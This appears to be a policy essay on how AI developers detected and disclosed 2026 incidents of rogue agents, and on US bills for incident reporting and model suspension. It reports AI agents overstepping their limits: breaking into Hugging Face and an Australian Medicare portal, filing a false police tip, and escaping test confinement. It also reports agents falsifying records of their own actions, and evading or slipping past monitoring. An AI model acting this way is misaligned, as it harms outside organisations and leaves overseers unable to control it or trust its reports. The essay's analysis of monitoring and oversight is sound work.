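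OpenAI disclosed the attack promptly in its first statement, on 21 July, but did not mention the missed warnings. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and gave no dates for the intrusion. Four days later, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cited a Reuters finding that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency", including the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI described the events of May and June at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement.

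That report is unusually frank in conceding that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on staff who used models for coding, rather than on research runs. It also says the current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is easier to claim about an attack the company has already studied.

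### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare breach came three weeks before the Hugging Face attack but became public two months after it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records.

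Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI told the agency 29 days later, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

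The government caused some of the later delay. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so they saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI had sent the email. Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government made the breach public on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

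Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its reason is understandable, since an early warning can turn out to be wrong, but Services Australia could have started checking its own server records on 12 August. Until OpenAI wrote to the agencies, only those responsible for the breach could judge how serious it was.

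### What Anthropic found when it looked

The Philadelphia incident did much less harm. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved murder, and the model entered a false report of seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

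ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police nine days later and also informed the White House. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". However, their own system had marked the tip as spam and no detective had received it. They would probably never have learned that an AI model wrote it if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

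On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real organisations. It stopped the tests, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The earliest case dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

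In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says of the duties in incident-reporting laws: "Every one of those duties begins the moment a company knows." A 72-hour deadline, like those in some proposals before Congress, would have brought forward the notice to Services Australia by about 26 days and the notice to the Philadelphia police by about six. It would not have shortened the 55 days and 72 days that passed before the developers knew. To shorten those delays, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents or search their logs.

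### What voluntary disclosure added

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Without these disclosures, outsiders would have known mainly about incidents victims happened to detect. The Medicare breach and the false police tip suggest that outsiders would have missed a lot.

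OpenAI published nineteen cases, but the total number of incidents is unknown. If OpenAI's search caught 80% of them and the company published everything it found, there were about 24. If it caught 30%, there were about 63. OpenAI also decided which cases to publish. The Next Web reports that outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

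Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, is quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* calling OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A story about an AI model getting past its maker's defences can advertise the model's abilities, and OpenAI's post invited security teams to apply for access to its models. The commercial appeal of the August report is harder to see, since customers learned from it that staff had seen an alert and let the test continue.

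Anthropic also published evidence that reflected badly on it, disclosing a failure that outsiders could hardly have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. But it corrected its February risk report, raising its assessment for that period from "very low" to "low", and warned that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

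Disclosure has drawbacks for companies, as Wagner's "penalty for knowledge" predicts. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer questions from legislators and regulators. Companies can also choose what to leave out when disclosure is voluntary. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had declined to give them information they had requested about its first three incidents. OpenAI has since asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, which would oblige its competitors to report as well.

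### Outside investigators and the October dismissals

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

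OpenAI said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They also found that agents had falsified the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a developer's logs.

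OpenAI deserves credit for letting the investigators in. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied more. But the investigators depended on such invitations, and they wrote that the danger of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders again had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents during training, so they did not check who at OpenAI knew what in May and June.

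In October, METR published a separate review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. It reported that researchers with deep access had found some training that OpenAI was not monitoring. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

On 9 October, about two weeks before that review appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

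The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show what information, if any, the researchers gave METR without permission, or whether it had anything to do with the October review. The closeness of the dates suggests a connection but proves little. A company can have good reasons to control such information, since details of how it monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. But an outside evaluator depends on staff to explain the data and identify what is missing. Employees who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably say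 less. California's whistleblower rule may not protect them, because it covers reports to managers and government authorities and does not mention private evaluators.

### Whether the companies chose not to look

An ordinary failure to monitor explains most of the Hugging Face case. A company trying to avoid bad news would be unlikely to install the tools that raised the alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Staff investigated both alerts but underestimated what they had found, and the team that had seen the first signs did not handle the response.

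The Medicare case also involved slow reporting. OpenAI had recorded the facts 29 days before it sent the email, and has admitted it should have written sooner. Yet it told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection. One difference is that Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have identified OpenAI, whereas Services Australia suspected nothing. That can't fully explain how developers behave, because Anthropic took three days to notify organisations that mostly hadn't noticed either.

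The best evidence for strategic non-measurement is how quickly Anthropic found its first three cases. The transcripts already existed, and a day's search was enough, so the company could have found the April incident much earlier. OpenAI could also have monitored its research runs before July, since it already monitored its coding agents. No law required either company to look, and each had something to lose if it found a problem. But people also fail to check because they don't expect a problem, and before July few developers seem to have expected their test agents to attack strangers.

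The searches after July are weak evidence about why nobody had searched before. Both companies searched much harder once they had reason to expect bad news, which a company trying to stay ignorant would avoid. But by then reporters and members of Congress knew that developers kept these logs and could search them, so continued silence would have looked like an admission, as it does for Grossman's apple seller once the buyers know he has counted the apples.

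The developers supplied nearly all the dates on which they learned of these incidents. A company that has published no incidents may have had none, or may never have gone through its logs. An investigator would need the emails and budget decisions from before July to establish whether anyone deliberately left research runs unmonitored. A court or a regulator with the right powers could demand those records, but an invited evaluator could not.

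## Bills before the US Congress and who would have to prove what

Under several bills in the US Congress, officials would receive evidence about frontier models without needing a developer's invitation. None had become law by early December 2026. Some also set out what the government would have to prove before it could stop a model, and the two most discussed proposals differ widely on this.

### Three proposals on the same five points

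The most detailed bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a longer draft they had published in June. According to the Institute for Law and AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support that draft, so a developer's own disclosure helped bring about the bill.

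Anthropic wrote the second proposal and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company said the draft put the proposals it had promoted since June into legal form.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

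| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, with outside checks on larger companies | The developer and outside evaluators | The Department of Energy |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer may pay the evaluators | The federal government |
| What finding triggers action | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | None, since every model above the threshold goes through testing |
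| Who must prove it, and to whom | Commerce, at its own hearing and then before a court that largely defers to it | Commerce, before a court that does not defer to it | Nobody has to prove a danger |
| What happens if there is no evidence | The model stays on sale, though the developer may face fines for skipping a check | The model stays on sale | A developer that withholds its model from testing may not release it |

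Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would keep a model off the market for lack of evidence. A developer would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights on request, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the model without cooperating. But the bill would not let the department block a model that does badly in the department's tests. The department would report the results and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

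### What FRONTIER would make companies find out

FRONTIER's duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount, if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each release, and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
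| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If Commerce set a demanding minimum, a developer could no longer comply by promising a trivial test. The fines would also be larger, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Forty days at the maximum fine would cancel the $40 million the developer in the earlier example gained by not testing.

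The yearly auditor would check whether a company had kept to its framework. The verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This test is close to the earlier formula for restricting a model, and verifiers would have the same trouble finding numbers for it.

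A verifier must report at least every six months, and its report goes to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The report also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to make the fixes its verifier recommends. The developer must say what it intends to do, and the verifier must say whether that plan is adequate. If the verifier finds the plan inadequate, the developer can generally keep selling the model unless Commerce finds an imminent risk.

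Developers would choose their own auditors and verifiers. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. Verifiers would also need a licence, which Commerce could grant only to organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which would give it a reason to put doubts in writing.

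Commercial pressure, however, would push verifiers to be lenient. Only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier, so one with two clients could lose half its income by annoying either of them. The licence is also the main check on a careless verifier, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, most organisations might refuse the work.

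Verification could also start late. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients, so the duty would never begin if Commerce licensed no one.

Two further choices would limit the evidence. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover models that became dangerous with less computing power. The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their June draft, although employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test.

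### Incident reports within 72 hours

Under FRONTIER, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California requires actual harm in both cases.

The bill does not define "loss of control". If the term covers the internal system takeover that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July, OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Commerce would at least have had a chance to ask why the tests were resuming.

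The rule would have helped Services Australia less, because FRONTIER has these reports sent to the Commerce Department and doesn't require anyone to warn the organisation the AI agent broke into.

### When Commerce could stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, including one still in development. To do so, the Secretary would normally have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the facts and reasons behind that finding.

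But the Secretary can act before making that finding by issuing a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days. The order needs only a preliminary determination, according to the bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing.

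The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce must share all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary runs the hearing, and Commerce decides whether it has met its own burden of proof.

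A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Apart from constitutional claims, the developer can't go to court until there is a final order. Even then, the court can interfere only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have produced the same shutdown without any court examining the evidence. But Anthropic would have received written conditions for lifting the order, and it could have seen Commerce's evidence by asking for a hearing.

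FRONTIER also gives a Secretary of Commerce who wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods for assessing this kind of risk, much as a developer may have a reason not to run a test. Before making a finding, Commerce must apply any such methods the Secretary has published. If there are none, Commerce doesn't need a technical assessment at all.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department might still be able to use its export powers by giving another reason, such as the foreign military use it cited in June.

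### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that on 10 June the company urged Congress to require independent safety tests and to leave state AI laws in place unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline.

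The October draft keeps a power to block models but makes it much harder to use. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, as Hashim (2026) explains in the Transformer newsletter article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

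Outside evaluators would register with Commerce and check developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

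The draft has no licensing system, so evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could also never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim thinks this is indefensible because AI is changing so fast and only another act of Congress could tighten the rules.

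Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the draft's instructions for judges. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A court that ignored that harm would be setting H, the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, to zero in the earlier formula, which raises the threshold for restriction to 100%. A judge would be unlikely to ignore the danger, since the petition would be about it, but the omission would help the developer's lawyers.

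Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment or automate AI research. But he concludes that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That seems right, since the Commerce Department stopped two models within a day in June.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft set out the company's existing ideas for offices that had asked to see them. It left out some newer ideas, including those in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on slowing the pace of AI, because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Cimino also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

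In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the reply inadequate. He accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but argues that offering this one as a starting point shows Anthropic would settle for too little. Better wording on state laws would not address the objections to self-certified evaluators or to the court procedure.

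### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer has a new model ready for release. In a small trial, novices with the model were three times as likely to finish some dangerous laboratory work as those without it, though the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 7 times. An outside expert puts the chance that the model could help a novice cause a catastrophe at 20%, above the earlier 5% threshold for restriction.

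Under FRONTIER, the company's verifier would use the earlier values of 19 and 1 to calculate an expected harm of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 and an expected benefit of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it should find the safeguards inadequate. If it also judged the risk imminent, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days. A larger trial might settle the question, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, longer than the suspension could last. Commerce would therefore probably need a final order, based on the same inconclusive evidence, to keep the model off the market until the results came in. If the verifier didn't judge the risk imminent, the release could go ahead.

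Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome would depend on what Commerce had to prove. If it had to show that the model more likely than not had the dangerous ability, a 20% chance would not be enough. Commerce could argue that the draft requires it to prove only a risk, and that a 20% chance of catastrophe is a risk. A judge who owed Commerce no deference might accept that argument, but the developer would reply that a chance of having an ability is not an imminent danger, and the model would probably go on sale.

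The Department of Energy would be best placed to resolve the doubt, because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let it test the model with the safeguards removed. But if its tests raised the probability to 60%, the department could only report the result. The developer could still release the model, because it would have cooperated.

### Whether outsiders can show that a risk is imminent

FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on the required scale. Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, even if the harm is months away. A model on sale that could guide someone through making a pathogen would qualify even if no one had yet tried to make one. A court might instead read "imminent" in its everyday sense and ask for signs that an attack was coming.

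On the literal reading, outsiders could supply some of the evidence about a public model by attacking its safeguards, as Amazon did with Fable, but they would usually need the developer's help to show what the model could do without those safeguards. On the everyday reading, Commerce would also need evidence that somebody was trying to misuse the model. Intelligence agencies might have some, but the developer's usage logs are the best record of what people ask a model to do.

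If a model is still inside the company that developed it, outsiders may not know whom to accuse. An order under FRONTIER must name the developer and the model, so after the Hugging Face attack, Commerce could not have written one until OpenAI recognised its own part.

FRONTIER's verifiers would have access to the largest companies' records, staff and systems. Commerce could ask for the verifiers' full reports and supporting material, or order an extra assessment. For smaller developers, Commerce would depend mostly on what the companies or their auditors reported. The bill would not give it a general power to test a model or demand the data behind a company's claims, which the European Commission can do in some cases.

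### The case for making the state prove its claim

Anthropic's draft rests on the principle that governments normally have to justify stopping lawful work, which includes releasing a model. A mistaken order could keep a model off the market for much of its commercial life and deprive customers of a tool they rely on. An official might also misuse the power to punish a company. That suspicion arose in June because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. A judge who has no part in that dispute is better placed to assess the evidence than the Secretary who issued the order.

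A process that requires a court's permission can still be fast. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within a day, and in urgent cases without first hearing from the other side. Congress could let Commerce seek a temporary order on limited evidence, then require much stronger evidence to extend it. That would give a developer an independent decision far sooner than FRONTIER does, without leaving a dangerous model on sale during a long trial.

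The principle is harder to defend when the developer controls the evidence. Commerce needs good tests if it must prove its case to a sceptical court, but evaluators who certify themselves and rely on developers for their fees may not provide them. Anthropic's draft requires more proof from the government than FRONTIER does, but gives it weaker means of getting that proof.

### What would happen to state laws

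Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). FRONTIER's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, enforce general laws and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

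Hashim expects both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are today.

A single national rule would spare developers from preparing similar reports for several states, and a federal agency could probably hire more specialists than any one state. But California is now considering mandatory outside verification and wider incident reporting, and FRONTIER would prevent it from imposing either on developers. That seems a lot for states to give up when Commerce can raise the federal thresholds but not lower them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding the states should at least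 create federal rules that can develop over time.

### Other proposals and the next Congress

Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced her own framework for catastrophic risks in the autumn. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits would give developers more reason to test well, which none of the three bills in the table does directly.

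Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. According to a November article in *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Such a ban doesn't depend on proof that a catastrophe is near, but someone would have to show that a particular system had one of the forbidden traits, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

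FRONTIER has moved little since July, when the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, should be a priority for the new Congress.
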